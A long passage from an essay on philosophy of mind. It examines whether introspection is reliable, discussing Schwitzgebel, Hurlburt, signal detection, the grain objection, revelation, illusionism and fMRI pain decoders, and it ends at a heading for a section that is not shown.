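He finds similar trouble with emotion. When his wife says he seems angry about having to do the dishes again, he reflects, sincerely tries to find the anger, and says he isn't angry, but he thinks she is usually right in such situations. He thinks that at least sometimes he feels the anger and fails to recognise it, rather than being angry without feeling it.

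From cases like these he concludes that we are bad at introspecting in general. As *On the Unreliability of Introspection* points out, he argues from case studies rather than abstract principles, so his conclusion depends heavily on which cases he chose. He admits that it is hard to go badly wrong about a vivid pain or a bright red patch in the centre of vision, and complains that optimists bias the argument by using only these examples. The same complaint applies to a pessimist who prefers mixed emotions and peripheral vision. But he is right that even pain has doubtful cases, such as a twinge that might be an itch, or a footballer who sincerely denies that he is hurt.

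### The dispute over thought without images

Psychologists had run into the same difficulty in the first years of the twentieth century, when several laboratories trained people to observe their own experience under controlled conditions. Oswald Külpe's group at Würzburg reported that some conscious thoughts came with no images at all. A person might lift two weights and judge the second heavier, yet find no mental picture or silent words that made up the judgment. Edward Titchener, at Cornell, held that conscious thought is always made of images and sensations. His trained observers looked for images and found them, though they were often very faint.

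Each side could accuse the other of training its observers badly. Titchener often warned his students against what he called the stimulus error, describing the object instead of the experience of it, and he could say that the Würzburg observers had made this error by describing what they were thinking about. Külpe's group could say that Titchener's students had learned to find images because he expected them. A third laboratory could not have settled the dispute, because it would have had to train its observers too, and each could introspect only their own mind.

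The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the most famous of several disputes that made introspective psychology look hopeless by the 1910s, when Watson and other behaviourists attacked it. But the same psychologists agreed about a good deal. They worked out how experienced colours vary in hue, saturation and lightness, how faint a stimulus can be before people stop experiencing it, and how much it must change before they notice a difference. In these studies an experimenter could make a light slightly brighter and check whether the reports changed accordingly. Experimenters couldn't run the same check on wordless thoughts, because nobody knew how to produce one of a known strength in an observer.

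Philosophers still disagree about whether thinking has an experiential character of its own. In 2002, professional philosophers spent a week on the question at a seminar that Chalmers and David Hoy held in California. At the end, 17 said that it did and eight disagreed. Schwitzgebel, who was there, says that if introspection were as good as eyesight, they should have agreed about this as easily as about whether there was a table in the room.

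He invites his readers to think of the Prince of Wales, set aside any mental picture or inner words, and ask whether anything is left. Many won't be able to say. Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as "thought", but it would be surprising if 25 philosophers still disagreed after a week of discussion only because they used the word differently.

### Melanie's beeper

The American psychologist Russell Hurlburt believes that people can do much better if they stick to particular moments. His volunteers wear a beeper during their ordinary day. It goes off at long, unpredictable intervals, and they note what they were experiencing just before the sound. He later interviews them about each moment. Because the beep takes them by surprise, they don't have to observe an experience while they are having it, which Titchener's students found difficult.

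In *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007), Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel interviewed a young woman they call Melanie and argued about how far to believe her. Hurlburt distrusts people's generalizations about their experience, but thinks they can describe a single moment accurately if the interviewer is careful and helps them put their preconceptions aside. Schwitzgebel thinks even a single moment leaves plenty of room for error, because Melanie has to remember it, find words for it, and resist her own ideas about what it must have been like.

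Melanie was also one of the people who told Schwitzgebel that a wide area looks clear to them. For him, this shows how wrong a sincere and careful person can be. Hurlburt can set it aside as the kind of generalisation he distrusts. Neither could check what Melanie had experienced, so each could fit what she said into the view he already held.

### Beliefs about vision and the experience of the moment

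Hurlburt's distinction suggests a reply to Schwitzgebel. People who say that their whole visual field is sharp may be repeating a theory of vision picked up from photographs and films rather than reporting an experience. If so, the theory is wrong, but their introspection at any given moment may still be good. After all, the people who tried the exercise with the book discovered their mistake *by* introspecting, and Schwitzgebel says he believes they really did discover it.

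This reply is good enough to limit his conclusion to untrained introspection, the only kind his title mentions. He accepts that practice might help, but sees no strong evidence yet that it does. *Naive Introspection in the Philosophy of Perception* (2021) argues that some early experimental psychologists had serious worries about how to collect data by introspection, and that the same worries apply to present-day philosophers of perception, who do not acknowledge them.

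But we probably cannot separate the introspecting from the beliefs so neatly. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Introspection, What?*, describes looking out of his window at a tree. He fixes his eyes on the rightmost branches and judges that his experience of the left side is indistinct. He reaches this judgement partly by trying and failing to make out the leaves on the left. He also draws on what he knows about trees, what he expects to see, and a habit of comparing vision to a picture. He thinks most introspective judgements come from a mixture of this kind, and that no pure introspective process underlies them. If so, a false theory of vision can distort a person's judgement about their present experience.

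Failing to make out the leaves is good evidence about the edge of one's vision, and a person who relies more on that evidence and less on photographs should judge better. The philosophers Tim Bayne and Maja Spener argued in *Introspective Humility* (2010) that some introspective judgements are secure and others are not, which leaves the problem of telling them apart.

### Strong experiences and faint ones

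In *Introspection Is Signal Detection*, Morales gives an answer that doesn't treat introspection as a special power. Signal detection theory began as a way to measure how well radar operators could tell aircraft from noise on their screens. Psychologists later applied it to perception.

Suppose a psychologist shows someone a dim light on 100 trials and no light on another 100. The person says "yes" on 80 of the trials with a light (hits) and on 20 of the trials without one (false alarms). To measure how well they tell the two apart, the psychologist calculates a number called d′ ("d prime"):

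d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For 80 per cent it is about 0.84, and for 20 per cent about −0.84, so d′ is about 1.68. If the light is fainter and the person has 60 hits and 40 false alarms, the values of *z* are about 0.25 and −0.25, and d′ falls to about 0.51. Someone only guessing would score 0.

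The formula matters because hits alone can mislead. Another person, shown the fainter light, might say "yes" much more readily and get 80 hits, as many as the first person, but also 63 false alarms. Their d′ is only about 0.51. They are no better at seeing the faint light and merely require less evidence before saying "yes".

In Morales's account, the experience takes the place of the light. When we attend to a strong experience, it usually produces a strong internal signal, while a faint experience usually produces a weak one that is easier to confuse with noise. So people should be very accurate about severe toothaches and much less accurate about mild ones.

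Morales imagines a patient who takes strong painkillers for a toothache. An hour later the pain is slight, and the patient wrongly judges that it has gone. A second patient has the same slight pain but knows from experience that such pains take hours to disappear, and so correctly judges that it is still there. The two introspect equally well, but the second needs less evidence to say "yes". Morales also discusses anaesthetised patients who yelp in pain when the dentist has only switched on the drill. Fear may have strengthened the signal, or it may have made them readier to call a weak signal pain.

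If Morales is right, Shoemaker was wrong to think that a rational person who is in pain, and has the concept of pain, must believe they are in pain. Whether they believe it will depend on how strong the pain is. Morales supports this with a study of patients with damage to the front of the brain. The patients performed a visual task normally, but were about half as good as other people at judging their own performance. He admits that judging one's performance is not quite the same as introspecting one's experience, but thinks the difference matters little in practice.

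The model fits the secure cases that both sides accept, and it explains why examples such as severe pain make introspection look infallible. But the model is hard to quantify, because we cannot count the patient's hits and false alarms. The psychologist with the light knows on which trials it was on, but nobody has such a record for the patient's slight pain.

This difficulty affects what Morales says about the edge of vision. He thinks that Cohen's participants had vivid, colourful experiences at the edge and introspected them accurately, and that their perception was at fault because it produced vivid experiences from weak signals, which psychologists call inflation. But our main reason for thinking that these experiences were vivid is that people say so, often with great confidence, so we can't use their vividness to show that the reports are accurate. And the people who tried Schwitzgebel's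 exercise reported much less vivid experiences. Strength is also little help with imageless thought, where the two laboratories disagreed mainly about what kind of experience they had found.

### Checking introspection as we check eyesight

An optician who tests your eyes with a chart knows which letters are on it. Anyone who doubts the result can walk up to the chart, photograph it or trace the letters with a finger. These checks all rely on perception at some point, but one sense or person can correct another. Only one person can introspect a given pain, and they have no equivalent of the chart to check whether it is there.

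Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, thinks scientists can get round this, as they did with temperature. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with how hot or cold things felt. Now we trust the thermometer over our hands. He imagines dipping a hand into one bucket of water and then into another that feels much warmer, though a thermometer gives the same reading for both. The water temperatures may really differ, but thermometers and hands agree so often that they must be responding to the same thing. If we can find nothing wrong with the thermometer, the best explanation is that the feeling of extra warmth was an error.

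He proposes treating introspective reports in the same way, and his example is mental imagery. Some people say that they have no mental images. Those who do have them tend to show certain effects, which are absent or much weaker in people who report having none:

- If they imagine a green pattern, and a device then shows a different colour to each eye, they are more likely to see green first.
- Their skin shows signs of fear when they read a frightening story.
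- Their pupils respond when they imagine something bright.

If somebody claims to have vivid images but shows none of these effects, and nothing has gone wrong with the tests, Mckilliam says we should conclude that they are mistaken about their own experience. If somebody denies having images but shows all three effects, it is harder to decide, because their images might be unconscious. He would then look for other signs that there is a group of people who have only unconscious images.

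Psychologists have confirmed some introspective reports by similar means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1978 experiment in which people judged whether two letters, such as M and O, were in alphabetical order. Some said they had run silently through the letters in between, and the more letters they reported running through, the longer they had taken to answer. Others said the answer had come automatically, and they answered quickly however far apart the letters were.

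A test based on introspective reports can correct even an error that everybody makes, provided that most of the reports it started from were right. Sceptics will object that such a test can't overrule the reports that give it its authority, but thermometers correct our sense of touch in the same way. A deep cellar feels cool to everyone in summer and warm in winter, though a thermometer shows that its temperature hardly changes. We believe the thermometer because it agrees with our sense of touch about so many other things.

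This is harder to apply to the edge of vision. In the centre, where even Schwitzgebel mostly trusts the reports, people who say that something looks sharp can usually make out its details. Near the edge that ability drops steeply, which suggests that sharp experience drops with it, but anyone who believes in inflation will say that experience there stays sharper than the ability suggests. A similar dispute concerns blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can locate objects that they deny seeing. Mckilliam says that taking either side may look arbitrary while reports and behaviour are the only evidence, and that researchers should look for further differences that only one explanation predicts. For Cohen's participants, the best candidate would be a brain process that reliably accompanies reports of colour in the centre of vision. If that process continued for the edge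 of the scene after the colour there was removed, Morales would probably be right, and if it stopped, their experience probably turned grey without their noticing.

Pain is an even harder case, because doctors have no measurement that they generally accept over a patient's report of present pain. A dentist who suspects that a nervous patient is afraid rather than in pain can check the anaesthetic, but can't establish that the patient feels no pain.

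## A uniform patch of colour: what follows if introspection misrepresents experience

If people can be wrong about how much of a desk looks sharp to them, they may also be wrong about features that make experience seem so unlike brain activity, such as its smoothness. If you stand close to an evenly pink wall and attend to how it looks, you will probably find an unbroken expanse. The brain activity that goes with it consists of an enormous number of separate events, in which nerve cells fire and charged particles cross their membranes. According to the grain objection, something smooth can't be the same thing as something so grainy.

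### Sellars's pink ice cube

The best-known version, by the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1962) in *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*, starts with a pink ice cube, which according to physics is a system of colourless particles. A system can have a property that its parts lack. Pieces of wood make up a ladder if they have the right shapes and fit together in the right way, though none of the pieces is a ladder. But pinkness doesn't seem to come from the arrangement of colourless things in this way. The cube looks pink in every region, however small, which Sellars calls ultimate homogeneity.

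Descartes and other early modern thinkers dealt with the problem by moving the colour from the cube to the perceiver's mind. Sellars points out that the same problem then arises there. A pink expanse in experience consists of smaller pink expanses, and those of smaller ones still. The state of a group of neurons consists of the states of smaller groups, but this division stops at the single neuron, which isn't a group. Supposing that each particle in the brain is pink would not help, since it makes no sense to say that the particles of physics have colours.

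Sellars thought only sensations raise this difficulty. If somebody telegraphs us the moves of a chess game, we know what castling is without knowing what the pieces look like, because we think of it in terms of its role in the game. He held that we think of thoughts in this way too, so a thought could be brain activity. But we think of a sensation of pink in terms of its quality, and we can't find that quality in the neurons.

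As an argument against identifying the two, the objection goes like this:

1. The experience of the pink wall is smooth.
2. The brain activity that goes with it is not smooth.
3. If the experience were the brain activity, whatever was true of one would be true of the other.
4. So the experience is not the brain activity.

Churchland's story about John and the aspirin doesn't answer this, because it turns on John's ignorance, whereas smoothness is supposed to be a feature of the experience itself. Someone might instead deny the second step, because physics may turn out to describe continuous fields rather than particles. Roelofs (2020), in *Consciousness, Revelation, and Confusion*, thinks this too easy, because there are abrupt differences in the brain between a potassium ion and the empty space beside it, whatever fundamental physics describes.

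Sellars himself did not become a dualist. He thought that scientists would eventually have to explain why ice cubes even *seem* pink, and that they couldn't do so if their theories left out sensations. He suggested that physicists might one day stop treating particles as basic, and that sensory qualities might then belong to continuous processes that occur only in something like a brain. According to Closer To Truth's *Sellars’s Sensa Beyond the Given*, he later called these "sensa" and counted them as physical, though present-day physics does not include them.

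### Why the objection is hardest for Russell

Many physicalists have a quick reply. If Armstrong was right that introspection is one part of the brain scanning another, the scanner may miss the detail. *The Grain Problem* (1993), by the British philosopher Michael Lockwood, gives the example of a newspaper photograph, which consists of black dots but looks like continuous patches of grey at a normal distance. Similarly, physicalists who appeal to phenomenal concepts can say that a person who thinks "this feeling" learns nothing about what the feeling consists of.

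Russell can't say either of these things, because he held that a sensation is a brain event and that the person who has it knows what this event is like in itself. On his view, nothing comes between the person and the event that could blur it. Lockwood thinks Russell's approach is the only promising one, so he takes the objection very seriously.

Lockwood also denies that introspection is an additional sense. Somebody watching tennis on television can stop following the players and attend to the picture, perhaps to check the contrast, but they are still using their eyes and looking at the same screen. Lockwood thinks introspection is a similar change of attention and involves no inner picture of the experience. Even if there were an inner picture, he says, we would have to ask why that picture was smooth.

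Lockwood finds two difficulties besides smoothness. Physical things have a layout in three dimensions, but introspection reveals no single layout that includes sights, sounds and itches. Experiences also vary far more than their ingredients seem to allow. Neurons in the brain's hearing and visual areas are much alike, but a bang is nothing like a flash. Lockwood compares this to painting a Turner sunset with only black and white paint. If we supposed that every particle has a trace of colour to account for this variety, we would have to explain why the colour disappears when the same particles take part in a smell.

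Grover Maxwell, who revived Russell's view, asked in 1978 how "a smooth, continuous expanse of red" could involve separate interactions among vast numbers of electrons and ions. He hoped to find a matching structure in the brain at a "middle-sized" level, larger than particles but smaller than the objects we handle. Lockwood replies that this could mean two things. Middle-sized structure may just be the small structure described more broadly, as the temperature of water is the motion of its molecules. But that would not explain why we are aware of the broad structure and none of the detail. Or an entirely new quality may appear when enough particles come together, so that a ring of separate electrical discharges produces a perfectly smooth field around it. Lockwood doesn't believe this, because no known field is like that and quantum mechanics seems to rule it out.

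Lockwood's own suggestion also draws on quantum mechanics. Physicists can describe the same system using many different sets of measurable quantities, none more basic than the others. Lockwood proposes that a conscious person is aware of their brain through one set, while a physiologist describes it through another. The smooth description and the grainy one could then both be accurate. This is a good reason to question the assumption that only the smallest details are fully real. But the proposal requires one set to be special for consciousness, and by Lockwood's account quantum mechanics gives no set a special status.

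### What the objection assumes about introspection

In the first step, we infer that the experience *is* smooth because it *seems* smooth. This assumes that an experience is as it seems.

Failing to notice parts is different from noticing that there are none. Each of your eyes has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, but never noticing it doesn't mean you have observed that your retina is complete. If we merely fail to find parts in the pink patch, we can conclude that it has none only if introspection shows us everything about an experience. If we positively find it smooth, we need to assume only that introspection doesn't mislead us. Roelofs treats these as separate arguments and tries to answer both on behalf of panpsychists.

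Roelofs distinguishes illusions from easy misjudgements. A stick half under water looks bent however hard we think about it. A speech may strike us as beautiful and then, when we reflect, as sickly, but only our first judgement was wrong. Roelofs treats the apparent smoothness of experience as an easy misjudgement of this kind. On this view, our minds contain countless tiny experiences that we can attend to only in bulk, so we easily suppose that they are one smooth thing.

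That might be right, but the comparison is imperfect. The speech stops seeming beautiful once we think about it, whereas the pink patch seems just as smooth to someone who has read about neurons. Roelofs can explain this only by saying that we cannot pick out the tiny experiences one by one, and we have no evidence of them apart from the theory.

Others say that the experience represents the *wall* as smooth without being smooth itself, just as the sentence "the wall is smooth" has gaps between its words. Roelofs reports that critics find this insufficient, because the experience itself seems smooth, and nobody would say that of a sentence. Still, the reply shows how easily we might move from "this looks smooth" to "my experience is smooth" without noticing.

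### Revelation, strong and weak

Anyone who believes in revelation will accept everything the grain objection requires. According to Liu's *Phenomenal Experience and the Thesis of Revelation*, Mark Johnston introduced the term "revelation" in 1992 for the view that seeing a colour shows us its whole nature. The parallel view about experience is that having an experience and attending to it shows us its whole nature.

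The American materialist David Lewis discussed this view in *Should a Materialist Believe in Qualia?* (1995). Qualia are the qualities that make an experience feel as it does. Lewis thought our ordinary idea of experience includes the claim that we know exactly what these qualities are. This requires more than knowing what something is in the everyday sense, in which people knew what water was long before anyone knew that it was H2O. According to this idea, somebody who tastes Vegemite for the first time learns the quality of that taste as thoroughly as a chemist knows what water is.

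On Liu's more precise version, having an experience with a quality Q puts you in a position to know a truth of the form "Q is X", where "X" captures what Q essentially is, just as "a closed shape with three sides" captures what it is to be a triangle. You may only be able to express X by saying that Q is like *that*.

If revelation is true, the standard kind of physicalism is false. If pain is essentially the firing of C-fibres, revelation implies that anyone in pain could discover, just by attending to it, that C-fibres were firing, and nobody can. Lewis therefore rejected revelation. In a footnote that Roelofs quotes, Lewis connects revelation with the grain objection. He says that if the qualities of our experience had a hidden grain and we didn't know which way it ran, we wouldn't know exactly what those qualities were. He concluded that nothing fits our ordinary idea of qualia perfectly,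 but that something probably fits it well enough to deserve the name.

Philip Goff, a British philosopher and panpsychist, accepts revelation. He argued in 2017 that the philosophical case against consciousness being physical depends on whether revelation is true.

Stoljar (2005), in *Lewis On Revelation*, doubts that ordinary people believe anything as strong as revelation. He remarks that, according to common sense, the average goat feels pain but is not a potential metaphysician of pain. He separates revelation from more modest claims, such as that someone in pain can know that they are in pain, or that they understand what pain is. We can accept both of these and still deny that the sufferer knows the *whole* nature of the pain, and neither is enough to establish whether a pain has grain.

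A weaker form of revelation holds that having an experience reveals only part of its nature. Goff replies that we could then separate the known part of the quality from the unknown part and repeat the argument against physicalism using only the known part. This may work for the argument about C-fibres. In the case of the pink wall, however, smoothness may not belong to the known part, so the grain objection needs a further reason to think it does.

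Neels (2021), in *Goff's Revelation Thesis and the Epistemology of Colour Discrimination*, argues that revelation is false because it would make any two qualities that we can't tell apart identical. In a row of paint samples, each may look exactly like the next, although the first is obviously pinker than the last. If every neighbouring pair gave us the same quality of experience, the first and last would too, and they don't. So some neighbours must differ in a way that we can't detect. A defender could reply that a sample looks slightly different depending on which of its neighbours we compare it with. That may be true, but a defender who says this concedes that the quality of an experience is hard to pin down by attending to it.

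The strong form of revelation seems to have little in its favour except that many philosophers find it obvious. When I attend to the pink of the wall, I do learn what it is like to see it, and I naturally feel that nothing could be hidden. But we would expect to have that feeling whether or not something was hidden.

### Pereboom's hypothesis

Derk Pereboom allows for a much larger error. In *Consciousness and the Prospects of Physicalism* (2011), he takes from Kant the idea that inner sense shows us our states only as they appear. He suggests that we may misrepresent our experiences in the same way every time we introspect. This doesn't require Kant's view that time is our contribution, or that we can know nothing about things in themselves. Liu (2020), in *Explaining the Intuition of Revelation*, quotes his proposal that introspection "represents phenomenal properties as having qualitative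 natures they do not in fact have".

Many people since Galileo have thought, roughly, that although we see a red quality spread over an apple's skin, the skin has only a tendency to reflect some wavelengths more than others. Pereboom hypothesizes that we may be making a similar mistake about the *experience* of red.

He offers this as an open possibility, which is all he needs, since he is defending physicalism against arguments that it can't be true. Perhaps Mary's experience lacks the quality she seems to discover on leaving her room. Likewise, the experience of the pink wall may be as grainy as the neurons but appear smooth to anyone who introspects it.

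Liu asks what this misrepresentation consists of. It may be a false belief, but having a pink experience seems quite different from believing that one has it. False beliefs about our own experience usually come from inattention or expectation. No amount of attention would correct this one, and people could hardly expect their experience to have a special pink quality if they had never come across one.

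Pereboom prefers to say that when we introspect, we have a second experience in which the first appears to have the pink quality. On his hypothesis the second experience has no such quality either, although it also seems to have one. To explain this, he allows for a third experience, and says that at some level there is only a belief. Liu replies that if there is nothing it is like to have any of these experiences, it is hard to see how they could together create the impression of pink.

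This is a serious problem for the full hypothesis. But a physicalist who only wants to answer the objection about smoothness can make the weaker claim that the experience really has its pink character and we are wrong only about its fine structure. The person then has an experience to misjudge, and we don't need a series of further experiences to explain the mistake. The weaker claim wouldn't solve Lockwood's problem about variety, because the difference between a bang and a flash is not a detail that we might have got wrong.

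### Illusionism and Strawson's reply

Illusionists deny that the felt qualities exist, and Liu counts Pereboom among them. The philosopher Keith Frankish, who gave the view its name in 2016, thinks that when we introspect we respond to real physical features of the brain but misrepresent them as having a special felt quality. If he is right, we don't need to explain how the brain produces such qualities or why they have no grain. Illusionists instead have to explain why nearly everyone is convinced that the qualities exist, which Frankish calls the illusion problem.

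François Kammerer, a philosopher sympathetic to illusionism, thinks illusionists also need to explain why their view sounds so absurd. We can accept that the stick in the water is straight even while it looks bent, but most people can't make sense of the suggestion that pain only *seems* to hurt. His explanation is that we all rely on a naive theory of the mind, according to which being fooled by an appearance itself means having an experience. To anyone who thinks this way, "experience is an illusion" will sound like a contradiction whether or not it is true.

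Sellars had already stated the main worry on behalf of Descartes. Scientists took the colour out of the ice cube and put it into the sensation. If we now take it out of the sensation as well, we cannot make sense of how anything could even *appear* coloured.

Galen Strawson thinks that the felt character of an experience is however it seems to the person having it. Someone who seems, in this sense, to be in agony is in agony. He adds that if illusionists are right, there has never been any suffering. Some illusionists say that suffering consists in having a certain belief. Strawson replies that they must then hold that having this belief is not at all unpleasant, even for a person being tortured.

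Illusionists can answer that Strawson uses "seem" in a sense they reject. If "it seems pink to me" means that I am having an experience with a pink quality, then the seeming guarantees the quality, but illusionists deny that anything seems pink in that sense, so Strawson's principle assumes what he wants to prove. If it means that I am disposed to judge that my experience has such a quality, then illusionists agree that it seems pink, but the judgement can be false, so the principle doesn't prove his conclusion. For example, people judged that their whole desk looked clear to them at once, and most of them later withdrew the judgement.

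This answer shows that illusionism is consistent but does little to make it credible, because a man with a severe toothache has better evidence that something hurts than anyone has for a theory of how introspection works. Illusionists can say that he is in a bodily state he desperately wants to end, and that this is enough to make his suffering matter, but he would probably say that he wants it to end because it hurts.

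Strawson's principle also gives the grain objection only limited support. He says in a footnote that the principle is compatible with our errors about "filling in", such as overlooking the gap at the blind spot. So someone could agree with him that the pink look of the wall is real and still think we are wrong to call that look perfectly smooth.

### Three conclusions about the gap

People can draw three conclusions about the unknowability claim from the errors of introspection. Each conclusion requires different further assumptions, and two of the three oppose each other.

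The most cautious conclusion is that introspective error removes a premise from some arguments for a gap between mind and brain. The error has to concern the feature that the argument relies on. The shoppers who misreported why they chose their stockings were wrong about a cause, so their mistake isn't relevant here. The people who tried Schwitzgebel's exercise with the book were wrong about the character of an experience, which is much closer to the kind of error needed. Their mistake doesn't show that the pink patch has grain. But the grain objection depends on our being right that it has none, so a good reason to doubt this is enough to weaken the objection.

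Losing revelation matters only to arguments that depend on it, and Stoljar thinks the argument from zombies doesn't. We can conceive of a perfect actor who behaves exactly like someone in pain but feels nothing, and this is a good objection to the view that pain is just a way of behaving. The objection doesn't require us to know the whole nature of pain, and Stoljar thinks the same is true of the zombie argument. If so, that argument survives the loss of revelation, and so does Levine's question of why C-fibre firing should feel like anything. Goff thinks the case against physicalism needs revelation, so for him losing it would matter much more.

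A bolder conclusion is that introspective error dissolves the gap, because there are no felt qualities to connect with the brain. This requires people to be wrong about whether experience has any felt quality, not just about its details. None of the experiments comes close to showing that. However we interpret Cohen's results, the people in the headsets were having experiences. The conclusion also depends on the explanation that Frankish and Kammerer are looking for. With that explanation, scientists would only have to explain why brains produce certain judgements about themselves, which they could study from the outside.

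One could also draw the opposite conclusion, that introspective error strengthens the claim that the link between mind and brain is unknowable. If introspection misinforms us about our own experiences, we don't properly know even one of the two things whose link we are trying to understand. This view is close to Kant's, and it needs more support than it first appears to.

For the link between mind and brain to be unknowable, introspection's errors would have to be impossible to correct. Mckilliam's comparison with thermometers gives some reason to think that we can correct at least a few of them. There would also have to be something about experience that perception can't reach. Kant thought there was, because he held that perception too gives us only appearances. Pereboom's defence of physicalism supports the opposite view. If the pink experience is brain activity of the kind that neuroscientists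 study, they can find out its real nature by perception, and the failure of introspection matters much less.

The argument also fails if introspection is too unreliable. We believe that experiences are linked to the brain because people report experiences that vary with what happens in their brains. If we stopped trusting those reports altogether, we would lose our reason to think there was a link at all. So anyone who argues this way has to hold that introspection is good enough to show that pains exist and depend on the brain, but not to show what they are. That position is possible, but it isn't quite McGinn's. He thinks that introspection fails to show how a pain depends on the brain, and his argument doesn't require introspection to be wrong about the pain.

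## Pain and pictures read from brain scans

Since people's experiences vary with what happens in their brains, we should be able to learn something about the experiences by looking at the brains. Neuroscientists can now often tell from a scan whether a volunteer's arm hurts, or which of a hundred short films the volunteer is watching. They infer these experiences from the brain, much as a dentist infers a toothache from a cavity.

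### How to build a decoder

A decoder is a formula that turns a recording of brain activity into a guess about what the person is experiencing. Wager, Atlas and colleagues built one of the best known, described in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain* (2013). They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue.

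1. They recorded brain activity. Twenty healthy volunteers lay in a scanner while a device heated their left forearm, 12 times at each of four levels. The lowest level was harmless warmth, at about 41°C on average, and the highest averaged about 47°C.
2. They paired each recording with a report. After each burst of heat, the volunteer rated it on a nine-point scale.
3. They fitted a formula. A computer searched for a weight, *w*, for each block of tissue, so that the weighted sum of the activity in all the blocks, *a*, came as close as possible to the ratings: predicted pain = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ
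4. They tested it on new data. The computer fitted the weights to 19 of the volunteers and used them to predict the ratings of the one left out, and did this for each volunteer in turn. On average it missed by just under one point.

Wager and colleagues call the resulting pattern of weights a neurologic signature. They measured its sensitivity, the proportion of painful cases it correctly identifies, and its specificity, the proportion of painless cases it correctly identifies. Both were 94 per cent or more when they compared painful heat with harmless warmth, and with moments when volunteers were expecting or remembering pain. When they applied the same weights to 33 new people in a different scanner, both were 93 per cent. These figures slightly overstate the signature's accuracy, because the researchers had to reset the cut-off between painful and painless for the new scanner, and they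 averaged each person's responses over many bursts of heat. Because of the averaging, the figures don't measure how well the signature could classify a single moment.

Two further studies, which brought the total to 114 people, tested what the signature responded to. In one, 40 people who had recently been through a painful break-up looked at photographs of their former partner and of a friend. The signature distinguished the two conditions no better than chance, although seeing the former partner was emotionally painful. In the other, 21 people received remifentanil, a powerful opioid painkiller. At the highest dose, the signature's response fell by 53 per cent, whether or not they knew they were getting the drug.

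The signature tracks more than the temperature applied to the arm, because among painful trials it still followed people's ratings after the researchers had allowed for temperature. It also responded more to strong harmless warmth than to mild warmth, so it seems to measure mostly pain and partly how strong a sensation is.

### How pain measures have fared since

Wager and colleagues applied heat to the forearms of healthy people, and warned against using the signature on patients yet. Other researchers doubted that brain responses of this kind were specific to pain. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* (2018) points out that touches and sounds that grab our attention as strongly as pain does produce very similar responses.

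People also differ widely in how much the same stimulus hurts them. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, gave 399 people identical laser pulses, and their average ratings ran from 0.8 to 9.9 on a ten-point scale. The researchers fitted a new decoder to data from half of these people and used it to predict how sensitive the other half were. It accounted for nearly a quarter of the variation in sensitivity among them, where guessing the average for everyone would account for none. It also worked to some extent with pressure and other kinds of heat, in data from 1,046 people in China, the United States and South Korea.

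When Zhang and colleagues tried Wager's signature on the same data, it failed to predict people's pain sensitivity in some groups, including one with patients who had lasting nerve pain after shingles. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Wager's group designed the signature mainly to follow changes within one person. Even the new decoder predicted only how much a laser pulse hurt these patients, not their lasting nerve pain.

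The difference between following one person and comparing several has turned out to be important. In *Neural encoding of pain is robust within but unstable between individuals*, Tiemann, Bott and colleagues (2026) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 161 people in Munich while a laser briefly hurt their hands, and repeated the experiment about four weeks later. They then tested their formulas on 111 people in Beijing.

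The formula for why some people feel more pain than others held up in the same people a month later but failed completely in Beijing. That failure may be partly due to the Beijing data, which had fewer pulses per person and younger volunteers. The formula for why one person's ratings vary from pulse to pulse, with the laser at the same strength, worked in both cities, though it accounted for only about 7 to 13 per cent of the variation. *Neural variability reliably encodes interindividual differences in the perception of pain intensity* (Zhang, Geng and Hu, 2025) used a different feature of the scalp recordings, how much they fluctuate, and found that it was linked to how well a person can tell stronger pains from weaker ones. This link held in several groups.

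Long-lasting pain is much harder to decode, partly because experimenters don't switch it on and off. *Exploring electroencephalographic chronic pain biomarkers*, a 2025 analysis that pooled many scalp recordings, accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in how much chronic pain people reported. Electrodes inside the brain do better. *Decoding Chronic Pain States from Distributed Intracranial Recordings* reports on six patients who were recorded over several days, with a separate decoder fitted to each. Given one moment of high pain and one of low pain, the typical decoder ranked them correctly 72 per cent of the time, and the decoders beat guessing in five of the six patients. But the useful signals differed greatly between patients.

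A brain scan is now quite good evidence of whether a healthy volunteer is in more pain than a minute ago. It is weak evidence of how much pain a stranger is in, and almost useless for the people whose reports of pain doctors most often doubt.

### When the report and the scan disagree

In *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes*, Botvinik-Nezer, Petre and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced a disagreement. They put the same cream on two patches of skin and told volunteers that one was a painkiller called "Prodicaine" and the other was inactive. During training, they secretly used less heat on the "Prodicaine" patch so that the cream seemed to work. They then scanned 392 people while applying equal heat to both patches.

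People rated the heat about 30 per cent lower where they thought they had the painkiller, but Wager's signature did not change. The researchers calculated odds of 23 to 1 in favour of no effect on it. In two trials reported in *The neurologic pain signature responds to nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory treatment vs placebo*, the signature likewise did not drop significantly in people with arthritic knees who took a placebo, even for 120 days.

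The volunteers may have felt as much pain as before but reported less because they expected relief. Or they may have felt less pain, while the signature tracked signals from the arm that the cream did not reduce. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues conclude that placebos work mainly on how the brain evaluates those signals. They also examined another pattern of brain activity, which earlier researchers had fitted to the part of people's pain ratings that the heat and Wager's signature together could not explain. That pattern did weaken with the placebo.

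This favours the volunteers, but only somewhat, because a pattern fitted to ratings may reflect how people settle on a number as well as how much they hurt. Still, it would be odd to trust the signature over the volunteers, since our only reason for calling it a measure of pain was that it matched what people said. Before we could trust a pain decoder over people's reports, as we can trust a thermometer over our hands, it would have to match those reports very closely across all sorts of people and pain, and none comes near that yet. Wager and colleagues say that a signature could not rule out pain with an unusual basis in the brain.

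Researchers use the volunteers' reports at the second and third steps, when they pair each scan with a rating and fit the weights. *Jaw muscle and joint psychophysics*, a 2025 review of research on jaw pain, calls the interpretation of such signatures "meaningless without the test subjects rating" the stimulus. If the volunteers had rated a tickle instead, the same arithmetic would have produced a tickle decoder, and no one could tell from the weights alone whether it decoded pain or a tickle.

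### Films described from brain activity

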